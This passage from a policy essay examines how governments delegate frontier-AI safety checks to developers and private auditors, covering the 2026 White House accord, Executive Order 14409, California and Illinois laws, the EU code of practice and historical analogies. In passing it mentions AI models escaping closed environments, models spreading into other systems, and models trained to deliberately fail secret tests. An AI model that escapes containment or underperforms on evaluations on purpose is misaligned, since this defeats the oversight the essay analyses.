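| Less competent agent with the same conflict | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 15 |
| Less competent outside evaluator | 0.625 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 34 |
| Highly competent outside evaluator | 1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 54 |

When the conflict of interest is strong, the government does better with a less competent agent. With *b* = 0.8, for example, *q* is highest at *s* = 1/(2*b*) = 0.625. When the conflict is weak, more competence always helps. These results depend on the assumption that competence weakens control, so they illustrate the dilemma but don't prove it. They also show why the choice of agent can matter more than the decision to delegate. In the earlier example, acting alone was worth 25, much more than letting developers test themselves but less than using either outside evaluator.

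Abbott and his colleagues also distinguish between governments that can command their agents and those that can only encourage them. They call it "orchestration" when a government enlists bodies that already have their own authority and steers them by persuasion and support. Most American arrangements for frontier AI are closer to orchestration than to a contract the government could enforce.

The next table puts the main arrangements roughly in order of control, from weakest to strongest, with Ball's proposal at the end.

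| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who chooses the checker | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Seoul commitments, 2023 and 2024 | Governments and companies | Mostly the company | The company | Nobody |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The White House and six companies | The company and an outside auditor | The company | Nobody under the accord |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal agencies, partly with developers | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | The government | Nobody under the order |
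| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state, for evaluators and auditors | Verification organisations | The developer, if it volunteers | The state can set conditions for evaluators |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, within the statute's requirements | An outside auditor | The developer | The state attorney general |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with the Commission's approval | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | The developer, for outside evaluators | The Commission, under the AI Act |
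| Ball's proposal | Licensed private bodies | The same bodies | The developer, among licensed bodies | The private body or a government commission, by removing legal protection |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nine more joined over the following year. The companies promised to test their models' security internally and externally, share information about risks and develop ways to detect AI-generated content, but each largely judged its own progress.

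After Trump won the 2024 election, the news site FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the promises they had made to the Biden administration. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The others may still have been complying, but the incoming government had little interest in holding companies to those promises.

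The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more precise. Sixteen companies, a partly different group, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each framework would set out the level at which the company considered each risk intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. However, each company decided for itself where to set the level and whether a model had reached it.

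*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the American commitments. It used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and gave credit for what companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

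The average is close to the *q* of 0.5 in the earlier worked example, but it measures something different. A company that guards its weights carefully but says nothing about it scores zero, and it may have good reason to keep its security details from thieves. Such a zero means that outsiders can't verify the promise, not that the company broke it. The scores may also give the commitments too much credit because, as FedScoop notes, it is unclear whether companies acted only because of the pledge.

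*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks that companies had published as promised. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore had causes other than a lack of known methods.

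The two studies together suggest that a deadline for publishing a document works better than a promise about its content. A company could keep its Seoul promise to publish a framework and still get one of the lowest grades for the framework's content. The grades cover written policies, and a company may be safer or less safe in practice than its policy suggests.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for models that get into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside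 auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

According to the National Law Review, banks and other listed companies have long used similar layers. These layers partly separate the managers who want to release a product from the people who judge whether it is safe. In a bank, though, a regulator and a large body of rules support the auditor.

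The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no method for their work. The government neither selects nor approves them, and companies don't have to publish the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but there is no penalty for ignoring it. It also does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious danger in a model the company is about to sell.

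It is debatable whether the accord is delegation. By signing it, the president endorsed the companies' role, which makes it more than pure self-regulation, but he attached no conditions that he could later enforce. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order, under which the government was to examine models itself. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the companies already took some of the steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents.

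The administration has since attached dates to the accord. Reuters reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By that date they will also announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

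Outsiders can easily check whether these dates are met, but the dates do not establish what counts as an adequate audit. The auditors are also to start a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired in December could begin by helping to write the standards, which would make good use of its expertise, but it would then be checking compliance with rules it had helped to write.

A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that advertised an independent audit it never commissioned could be deceiving its customers. But enforcement would punish the false statement, so a company could avoid it by making no claims about audits.

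The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group that Trump created on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. The group is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its report is due at about the same time as the companies' January deadline, so the group could use it to say whether they had met that deadline.

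The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A neutral body that collected information from each company would reduce this risk, which is one of Ball's arguments for an intermediary.

### The June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409 gives the government a larger role, though companies had some influence over its terms. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May, after executives had received invitations. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a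 model. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

A developer that submits an unreleased model also risks a leak. The order's text in the Federal Register calls for protection of confidential information and intellectual property, and for safeguards against leaks by insiders, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If an agency let a model leak, the developer would have to rely on some other law or agreement. When developers decide whether to take part, their trust in the government to protect their models may therefore matter as much as the length of the review.

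The order also asks the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, again voluntary, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members would look for software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. Government and industry interests are much closer here than in a decision to delay a release, because no member gains from leaving a hospital's software open to attack.

The testing framework is harder for outsiders to judge. The White House told industry about it at a meeting in August but did not say publicly what it contained, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The criteria for which models the framework covers were to be shared only with developers and researchers who needed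 them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, ranging from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump in September to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted the structure, standards and general requirements made public. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help those companies capture their regulator and give them an advantage over smaller and open-source developers.

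Keeping the test itself secret is easier to defend. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to fail them on purpose, and a criminal could learn which attacks worry the NSA. But without revealing the questions or the attacks, the agencies could publish how many models they reviewed, how long each review took and whether the developer fixed the problems they found. Without this information, Congress can't tell whether the voluntary arrangement is working.

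### Ball's licensed certifiers and California's law

Ball proposes encouraging developers to volunteer for private audits by protecting them from some lawsuits. A legislature would create a commission to license private certifiers, each with its own technical standards. A developer could choose a certifier, which would audit it once a year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that a user caused by misusing its model. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the certifier found that it no longer met the standards.

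The commission would supervise the certifiers. If it found that one had ignored a developer's violations, it could revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer that body had certified would immediately lose its protection. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing a lax certifier.

Ball defends the protection by comparing AI with other basic technologies. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the telephone company, and he thinks the uses of general intelligence are even harder to foresee. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By his figures, only about half the money awarded in such cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

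The telephone comparison is imperfect because a frontier model might help someone build a weapon he could not have built alone, while a telephone only carries a criminal's instructions. The developer is also best placed to make the model refuse. If a certificate removes the threat of lawsuits, the developer has less reason to do more than the certifier asks.

Ball's protection covers misuse by customers but leaves a company liable for what its own AI does during internal use, including escaping from a closed environment. OpenAI would therefore remain open to lawsuits over an incident like the Hugging Face attack, even if it were certified.

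The group penalty would be hard to use. If four of the six largest developers had the same certifier and only one had broken the rules, revoking the certifier's licence would also penalise the three that hadn't. A commission might hesitate to do that, and a large certifier could come to rely on this. Ball admits that the penalty is blunt and reserves it for serious misconduct. A fine or a temporary limit on new clients would be easier to impose, though his proposal deliberately gives the commission narrow powers.

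He does offer a compromise on liability. Developers could have full protection only up to a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that, they could lose the protection, or courts could presume they had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. This seems better suited to frontier AI, where the largest harms are the main reason for testing. It would also make certification less attractive to developers, who probably fear lawsuits over those harms most.

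Independent certifiers with the right skills are also hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them and may own shares in those companies. Ball suggests making staff sell these shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background. Each rule reduces the conflict of interest but may also leave the certifier with fewer people who can do the work, which is the trade-off in the governor's dilemma.

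California's Senate Bill 813 proposed a version of this idea. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). In its early form, the bill would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private organisation had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The state attorney general would have designated the certifying organisations.

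Legislators then reworked the bill. A later version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission with two levels of standard. The lower level would have required a system to comply with existing California law, and the higher level would have required it to go well beyond that. The commission would also have had procedures for suspending auditors.

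California Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January under the state's Government Operations Agency. Independent verification organisations will assess AI systems and must show that they have suitable expertise. At the same time, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

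These descriptions present the law as a system for assessing models and don't mention the immunity that was central to the 2025 bill. A developer might still want a certificate to reassure customers, or an insurer might ask for one. But developers have less reason to volunteer if they have something to hide, so a voluntary scheme may mainly assess the more careful companies. Even so, the registry could be useful, because other states and private buyers could require an auditor from California's list.

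### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, requires independent audits of frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call it the first state law to do so in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties, but not a yearly outside audit. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026 according to Levi and his co-authors, or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

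The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the version that legislators sent to the governor, which requires a large developer to write and publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. The law also regulates the auditor's access, how long records must be kept and which audit results become public.

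The framework covers internal use, which the EU AI Act may not reach, so an Illinois auditor could ask how a company controls its agents before it sells them. But the developer writes the framework, so a careless company may pass its audit by promising little, while a cautious one that sets itself demanding rules may fail. The statute can limit this problem by requiring each framework to cover certain subjects, but specifying how well it must address them is much harder.

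Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015 percent of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3 percent under the EU AI Act. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a published audit that found serious failings might hurt the developer more than the fine.

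### The European code and technical standards

The EU combines private expertise with much larger penalties. The AI Act sets out developers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from about a thousand others, including developers, researchers and campaign groups. They published the code in July 2025, and the Commission then approved it as an adequate way to comply with the Act.

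Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they must meet the AI Act's requirements either way. Most of the large American developers signed, though xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission can assess signatories mainly by whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by some other means and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

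The safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. A developer has to set out in advance which risks it will accept, test the model against them and report the results to the AI Office. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are short, such as two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, but they help only if the developer notices the incident.

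The code also asks for independent outside evaluators. A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators in time and could not find any. The second exception is realistic because few organisations can test a frontier model, but the requirement could have little effect until more such organisations exist.

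Technical standards could eventually replace the code. Under European law, a company that follows an approved "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission asks private standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and experts sent by companies do much of the work in committee meetings. Large companies can afford to send more experts than consumer groups, so they have an advantage even when every participant has the same formal rights.

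Standards bodies can also be slow. The European standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, missed their original 2025 deadline. The broad agreement that makes a standard acceptable to industry takes time to reach. But if the standards bodies fail to deliver, the AI Act lets the European Commission write common specifications itself. This makes its threat to take the task back more believable than similar threats in most American arrangements, where nobody has prepared a replacement.

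### Who hires the checker

A developer that tests its own model has an obvious conflict of interest. An outside auditor may have one too if the developer chooses and pays it, because an auditor that delays a profitable release may not get next year's contract. The accord, the Illinois law and the European code all leave the choice of auditor largely to the developer.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year field experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared this system with a reformed one, reporting the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

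In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The result shows that auditors can report much more honestly under different rules, but because the researchers changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the payment method alone.

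Governments could copy parts of this design. Developers could pay into a common fund, which a public agency could use to hire an evaluator for each model. California's registry might supply the candidates. The federal research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends would go further, because their main client is the government.

Measurements are harder to repeat in frontier AI than in a factory, where pollution inspectors measure dust in agreed units. AI evaluators may disagree about whether a model that completes half of a simulated attack is dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a federal plan proposed by OpenAI lists third-party audits and comparable safety reports as obligations without stating what has to be in place first. Evaluators would at least need agreed tests, enough access to the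 model and a secure place to run it.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. If only five evaluators are capable and all of them hope for other work from the same developers, picking one at random won't make it much more independent. A government could help by paying evaluators to train new staff and by barring them from selling other services to the companies they assess. Both would take time and money, and some of the best evaluators might prefer to work for a developer.

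## Do stalled talks push governments toward firms?

In 2026 the American government came to rely on tests that developers agree to and on auditors that developers choose, despite the conflicts of interest this creates. It also told the UN that it would not accept international control of AI. Perhaps the government turned to firms because no international agreement was in sight. If so, it would have delegated less had the talks gone better.

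When talks stall, Drezner expects national rules and empty declarations, while the political scientist Jessica Green expects private bodies to write rules that no government asked for.

| Prediction | What governments do after a stall | What private bodies do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled talks lead to delegation | Hand tasks to firms and auditors | Accept the tasks | Delegation that began before the stall |
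| Drezner | Act alone and sign declarations without force | Little that has much effect | Governments handing over important tasks while the great powers disagree |
| Green | Tolerate private rules, and perhaps endorse them later | Write rules without a mandate and persuade others to adopt them | Private rules that governments commissioned |

A government can pass a law, sign a declaration and endorse an industry scheme in the same year, so the predictions can all look right. But they differ on who acts first and when, and researchers can often check this in historical records.

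### Agents and entrepreneurs

In *Rethinking Private Authority*, Green (2014) distinguishes two ways private bodies come to make rules that others follow. Under "delegated authority", governments give a private body a task. Under "entrepreneurial authority", the private body writes rules on its own initiative and persuades others to adopt them. One of her examples of entrepreneurial authority, in an article for The Regulatory Review, is Walmart, which set sustainability standards for more than 200 products. No government had told Walmart to impose the standards, but suppliers had to meet them or lose it as a customer.

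In Green's theory, governments delegate when the powerful ones agree and a strong central institution exists, usually an international organisation. They need agreement to settle what the private body should do, and they need the institution to screen candidates and check their work. If powerful governments disagree and the institution is weak or missing, private entrepreneurs are more likely to take on the task without being asked.

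The entrepreneurs still need to give people a reason to follow their rules. Green (2010), in *Private Standards in the Climate Regime*, lists several. Ready-made rules save companies the work of writing their own. Companies that join early can influence the rules, prepare for later regulation and perhaps improve their reputation. A private body can sometimes make a company's promise more believable by checking it. To do any of this, the private body needs the relevant expertise before anyone asks for its help.

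Frontier AI seems to meet these conditions. Developers have the expertise, the United States and China disagree about the UN's role, and the UN's scientific panel can't demand a developer's records. Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed AI at the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, they had little interest in an ambitious new institution and even less money for one. Green's theory therefore predicts many private rules and little formal delegation.

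Drezner would agree about delegation, but he thinks private rules achieve little, whereas Green finds that some become the standard everyone uses.

### What environmental treaties show

In *Transnational delegation in global environmental governance*, Green (2018) studied a random sample of 152 environmental treaties concluded between 1902 and 2002. Green found delegation to private bodies throughout the period and describes it as rare but growing. It was more common in complex treaties, treaties about managing nature and treaties with a secretariat (a permanent staff).

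The answer depends partly on whether one counts treaties or the tasks they create, and Green found that the two methods produce very different patterns. For example, if a treaty creates ten tasks and gives one to a private body, it counts as a case of delegation when counting treaties, but counting by task shows that governments and their organisations kept the other nine.

The link with secretariats fits her theory, although the causation could run the other way. Governments that already plan to delegate tasks have a reason to create a secretariat to supervise the work.

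The evidence on agreement is less favourable to the theory. Green and Colgan (2013), in *Protecting Sovereignty, Protecting the Planet*, found that governments were more likely to delegate when their preferences differed. Their study also covers delegation to international organisations, so it doesn't directly contradict the claim about private bodies. A plausible explanation for the result is that governments that distrust each other but still want a treaty may prefer a neutral body to check compliance. Disagreement might therefore encourage delegation unless it is severe enough to prevent a treaty altogether.

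Green and Colgan also found that governments tend to delegate implementation and monitoring but rarely rule-making or enforcement, which would require them to give up more sovereignty. In frontier AI, this would mean that private evaluators run tests while governments set the thresholds and impose the penalties. The White House accord of September 2026 fits this pattern badly because it has no penalties.

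A larger problem is that the sample includes only concluded treaties, which leaves out talks that collapsed. It can therefore show when governments delegate within an agreement, but not whether they delegate because they couldn't reach one. Testing that requires looking at cases in which talks failed.

### Forests after Rio

Many governments, including the United States and several European countries, wanted the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro to produce a binding convention on forests. Malaysia, India and other developing countries opposed it because they regarded forests as a national resource, and they resented being lectured by countries that had cleared most of their own forests. The summit adopted a set of Forest Principles instead, with the words "non-legally binding" in the title.

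In October 1993, campaigners, timber traders and community groups met in Toronto and founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). It sets standards for managing forests, and independent certifiers check whether a forest meets them. Companies can put the council's label on wood from forests that pass. Judging only by the dates, failed talks appear to have led to private rules within 16 months.

But the Rio summit can't have caused the project, which was already under way. The Rainforest Alliance, an American campaign group, had launched a certification programme in 1989, and timber users and campaigners were discussing an international certification body by 1990. The summit may have made campaigners more determined, because it showed them that governments would not act soon. It probably also mattered that campaigners had tried and failed in 1989 to get the International Tropical Timber Organization,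 an intergovernmental body, to take up labelling.

Governments did not delegate in this case, since they had not asked for the council and its rules barred them from joining. Some did help it, though. In 1992 Austria passed a law requiring labels on tropical timber, and Malaysia and Indonesia objected that it broke international trade rules. Austria dropped the compulsory label the following year and put some money into private certification, including the FSC. This looks like substitution, since the government kept its aim and changed its instrument when the first one met too much opposition, but private certification replaced a national law rather than a treaty.

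Other governments later supported private schemes by buying certified products. Grabs, Auld and Cashore (2020), in *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection*, mention public purchasing as one of several forms of state support for private regulation. They also warn that scholars draw very different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on where they start. Someone who starts from strategic choices will notice retailers protecting themselves against boycotts, while someone who starts from power in supply chains will notice that large buyers in rich countries could impose conditions on producers in poorer ones. Neither explanation requires the treaty's failure to be the main cause.

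### The internet's address system

In May 1997, the Internet Society and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, backed a plan to put domain names under a new organisation linked to Geneva. The US Commerce Department did not accept the plan. It published its own in 1998 and signed an agreement with the newly created ICANN that November. The US government had stopped the engineers' earlier plan and then delegated the work on its own terms.

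Farrell and Newman, in *The Janus Face of the Liberal International Information Order*, add that the United States prevented the ITU from extending its authority to the internet and kept the ITU out of the forums where it negotiated the new arrangements with its allies. American officials, who had consulted closely with business, believed that open flows of information would help American companies and make other countries more liberal.

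The United States delegated to ICANN partly to prevent intergovernmental talks from taking over, not because talks had stalled. A researcher who noticed only that the internet had a private regulator and no treaty could easily mistake stalled talks for the cause.

Mueller's objection to Drezner, that one government with enough control can delegate alone, also applies to Green's theory. The United States delegated to ICANN despite Europe's dissatisfaction and without a strong international institution to supervise it. Green's theory comes from environmental treaties, where no government controls the atmosphere as the United States controlled the top of the internet's address system.

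### Two carbon rulebooks

Climate policy offers the best comparison, because governments delegated in one part of it and failed to act in another during the same years.

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a developed country could pay for a project that reduced emissions in a developing country and count the reduction toward its own target. Governments chose private firms, under an executive board, to check that the reductions from this arrangement, the Clean Development Mechanism, were real. According to Green in The Regulatory Review, large emitters including the United States, Canada and Australia favoured using private firms, and the decision was fairly quick. The climate convention's secretariat could oversee the firms.

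Supervising the firms was harder than delegating to them. In *Delegation and Accountability in the Clean Development Mechanism*, Green analysed 752 projects that firms submitted to the board between December 2004 and June 2007. Many oversight procedures seemed to work. But few firms qualified to check projects, which raised the risk of monopoly or collusion, and the board was slow to accredit more. She also found little evidence that routine inspections of the firms worked well.

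Governments had no such agreement on how a company should count its emissions. The European Union disagreed over emissions trading with a group that included the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia. That left the climate secretariat without a mandate to write accounting rules for companies, and it didn't have the staff either.

Companies and campaigners went ahead without governments. In 1997 BP developed its own method for measuring emissions so that its business units could trade them. The following year, BP, General Motors, Monsanto and the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, called for a common method. The institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, whose members are large companies, published the Greenhouse Gas Protocol in September 2001, with contributions from more than 300 people in about 200 organisations.

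The US Environmental Protection Agency became a major funder in 2001, about three years after the project began, and promised to use the protocol in its own voluntary reporting programme. This reassured companies that the government would take the protocol seriously. By 2010, nearly every register of company emissions that Green could find used the protocol, drew on it or described its own method as consistent with it. But only one of the seven emissions trading schemes then operating used it, mainly because the others measured emissions by factory or project, not by company.

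The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol* (2026) also describes governments as deadlocked when businesses and environmental groups began work on the protocol. The sequence therefore supports Green fairly well. Governments delegated where they agreed, but private bodies wrote the rules where governments disagreed, and a government endorsed those rules later.

The comparison is weak, however, because the same secretariat appears as a capable supervisor in one case and a weak institution in the other. Its capacity depended largely on what governments had authorised it to do, which depended on whether they agreed. Green's two conditions may therefore amount mostly to one, agreement among governments.

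The deadlock was also not enough by itself, because many companies adopted the protocol to prepare for emissions regulation that they expected governments to introduce eventually. A former official of the business council told Green that it was much easier to influence regulation early than to undo it later. Companies that expected the talks to fail for good would have had less reason to take part. *Voluntary global business initiatives and the international climate negotiations* similarly finds that use of the protocol depends largely on a policy framework that governments set up together.

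Later carbon standards support the same conclusion. *Order out of Chaos* (Green 2013) found that 73 percent of the private transnational standards in use dated from 2005 to 2009, after the Kyoto Protocol had entered into force. Of the standards that private bodies had created, 79 percent recognised rules made under Kyoto. Green suggests that the standard-setters were responding to Kyoto's limited lifespan and wanted rules that might outlast it. It seems at least as likely that a working treaty created a market for carbon credits, and that the market needed more rules. In that case the treaty and the private standards complemented each other. The figures should be read with some caution because they omit standards no longer in use, which were probably older on average.

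| Case | State of the talks | Who moved first | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Stewardship Council | Failed in 1992 | Campaigners and timber users, before the failure | Tolerated it, and some later supported it |
| ICANN | Washington kept them from taking over | Engineers, then the American government | The United States delegated |
| Clean Development Mechanism | Succeeded in 1997 | Governments | Delegated the checking |
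| Greenhouse Gas Protocol | Deadlocked over emissions trading | BP and two private organisations | Tolerated it, and the EPA endorsed it in 2001 |

Governments didn't respond to either deadlock by giving private bodies a mandate. Four cases can't establish a general rule, and scholars study these partly because the private bodies succeeded. Other negotiations have presumably failed without anyone writing rules afterward, and those attract less research.

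### Five positions on AI

The Paris summit of February 2025 is a reasonable date for the stall in AI talks, because governments did not produce the shared thresholds promised in Seoul and the United States refused to sign the final statement. The table compares the approaches governments used before and after the summit.

| Government | Position in talks | Instruments before February 2025 | Instruments since |
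|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed at Bletchley and Seoul; refused at Paris; endorsed the New Delhi text in February 2026; opened a dialogue with China that September | Chip controls (October 2022); company commitments (July 2023); order requiring developers to report test results (October 2023, revoked January 2025); voluntary testing agreements (2024) | Wider testing agreements (by May 2026); access order and Executive Order 14409 (June 2026); White House accord (September 2026) |
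| European Union | Signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris; Commission president signed the September 2026 call | AI Act proposed (April 2021) and in force (August 2024) | Code of practice (July 2025); duties on developers (August 2025); enforcement powers (August 2026) |
| Britain | Hosted Bletchley; refused at Paris; endorsed the New Delhi text; was not on the September 2026 call at its launch | Government institute testing models by agreement (from November 2023) | Much the same arrangement, under a new name (February 2025) |
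| China | Signed at Bletchley and Paris but not Seoul; endorsed the New Delhi text; wants the UN at the centre | Security assessments for public services (August 2023) | Labelling rules (September 2025) |
| Signatories of the September 2026 call | Want mandatory testing and a possible new institution | Varied; the AI Act covered those in the EU | No joint measure yet |

Of the governments compared here, only the United States clearly increased its use of firms after the stall. But its reliance on them began with the company commitments of July 2023, more than three months before the Bletchley summit, so stalled summit talks cannot have started it. They could still have strengthened an existing practice, which would fit the claim that stalled talks lead governments to delegate more. Even so, the growth after 2025 is weaker evidence for that claim than a change of direction would have been.

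The Seoul summit also fits the claim poorly. Governments there promised to work on shared thresholds, and companies made their own safety commitments. If firms' promises were a substitute for government agreement, they should have mattered less when the talks were going comparatively well. Instead, the two advanced together, and the companies' thresholds could have helped governments develop theirs.

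The European Union faced the same stall and continued with its AI Act, as Drezner predicts. But the Commission had proposed the Act two and a half years before Bletchley, so the stall can't have caused it. The EU also uses private expertise within the law, but the experts who drafted its code of practice began work in autumn 2024, before the Paris summit. China's rules on public AI services also predate the stall. Drezner's theory describes the results well (national rules alongside declarations with little in them), but the dates give his explanation less support.

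Britain changed its instruments the least. Government employees still do the testing at its institute, so firms have not taken over that work. The September 2026 signatories are almost a direct counterexample to the claim, since they responded to three years without binding rules by asking for some. Most of them host no frontier developer, however, so leaving the work to firms would have meant relying on foreign companies. Countries in that position may respond to a stall differently from those with their own developers.

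The United States announced its dialogue with China only days before the accord. If it had turned to firms because it couldn't negotiate with its main rival, the accord would more likely have come at a low point in that relationship than in the week when talks resumed. The dialogue was too vague to replace anything, and the UN talks were still stuck. But anyone who claims that stalled talks push governments toward firms has to specify which talks matter. Some negotiation on AI is stalled at almost any time, so if any stall counts, delegation will always seem to follow one.

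Green's prediction is more accurate about the form of the private rules. Anthropic published its first policy for handling dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and other developers later published their own. The accord then endorsed controls that companies had already partly adopted or promised, much as the EPA endorsed the Greenhouse Gas Protocol after others had written it. But the White House was involved in the July 2023 commitments, so these were never purely private. And if a government's later endorsement counts as delegation, Green's two categories describe successive stages of the same arrangement. On that basis, a weaker version of the original claim could hold, in which deadlock leaves room for private rules and governments later endorse them because no others are available.

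### Causes that could produce both

The administration's dislike of regulation could explain the American part of the table without any effect from stalled talks. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order on reporting test results, and three weeks later Vice President Vance warned the Paris summit against too much regulation. A government that objects to binding rules will tend to reject them abroad, which helps to stall talks, and at home, which leaves the work to firms. Stalled talks and reliance on firms will therefore occur together.

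An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 50 governments dislike regulation and 50 don't. Of the 50 that dislike it, 40 are in talks that stall. In this group, 70 percent delegate to firms whether or not their talks stall. Of the other 50, only 10 are in talks that stall, and 20 percent delegate either way.

| | Talks stalled | Talks did not stall |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that dislike regulation | 28 of 40 delegate | 7 of 10 delegate |
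| Other governments | 2 of 10 delegate | 8 of 40 delegate |
| All governments | 30 of 50 (60 percent) | 15 of 50 (30 percent) |

Stalled talks have no effect on any government's likelihood of delegating, as each of the first two rows shows. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that they double the rate of delegation, because governments whose talks stalled are twice as likely to delegate overall.

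The agent incidents of summer 2026 are another possible cause. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as Washington's answer to a run of safety failures. The incidents probably explain why the White House acted in September, and its dislike of regulation helps explain why it chose an accord. Other governments responded differently to the same incidents. The European Commission sent formal questions to the developers, and leaders of 20 countries called for mandatory testing. These differences must come largely from something other than the incidents, such as the governments' views on regulation, their legal powers or whether they host developers.

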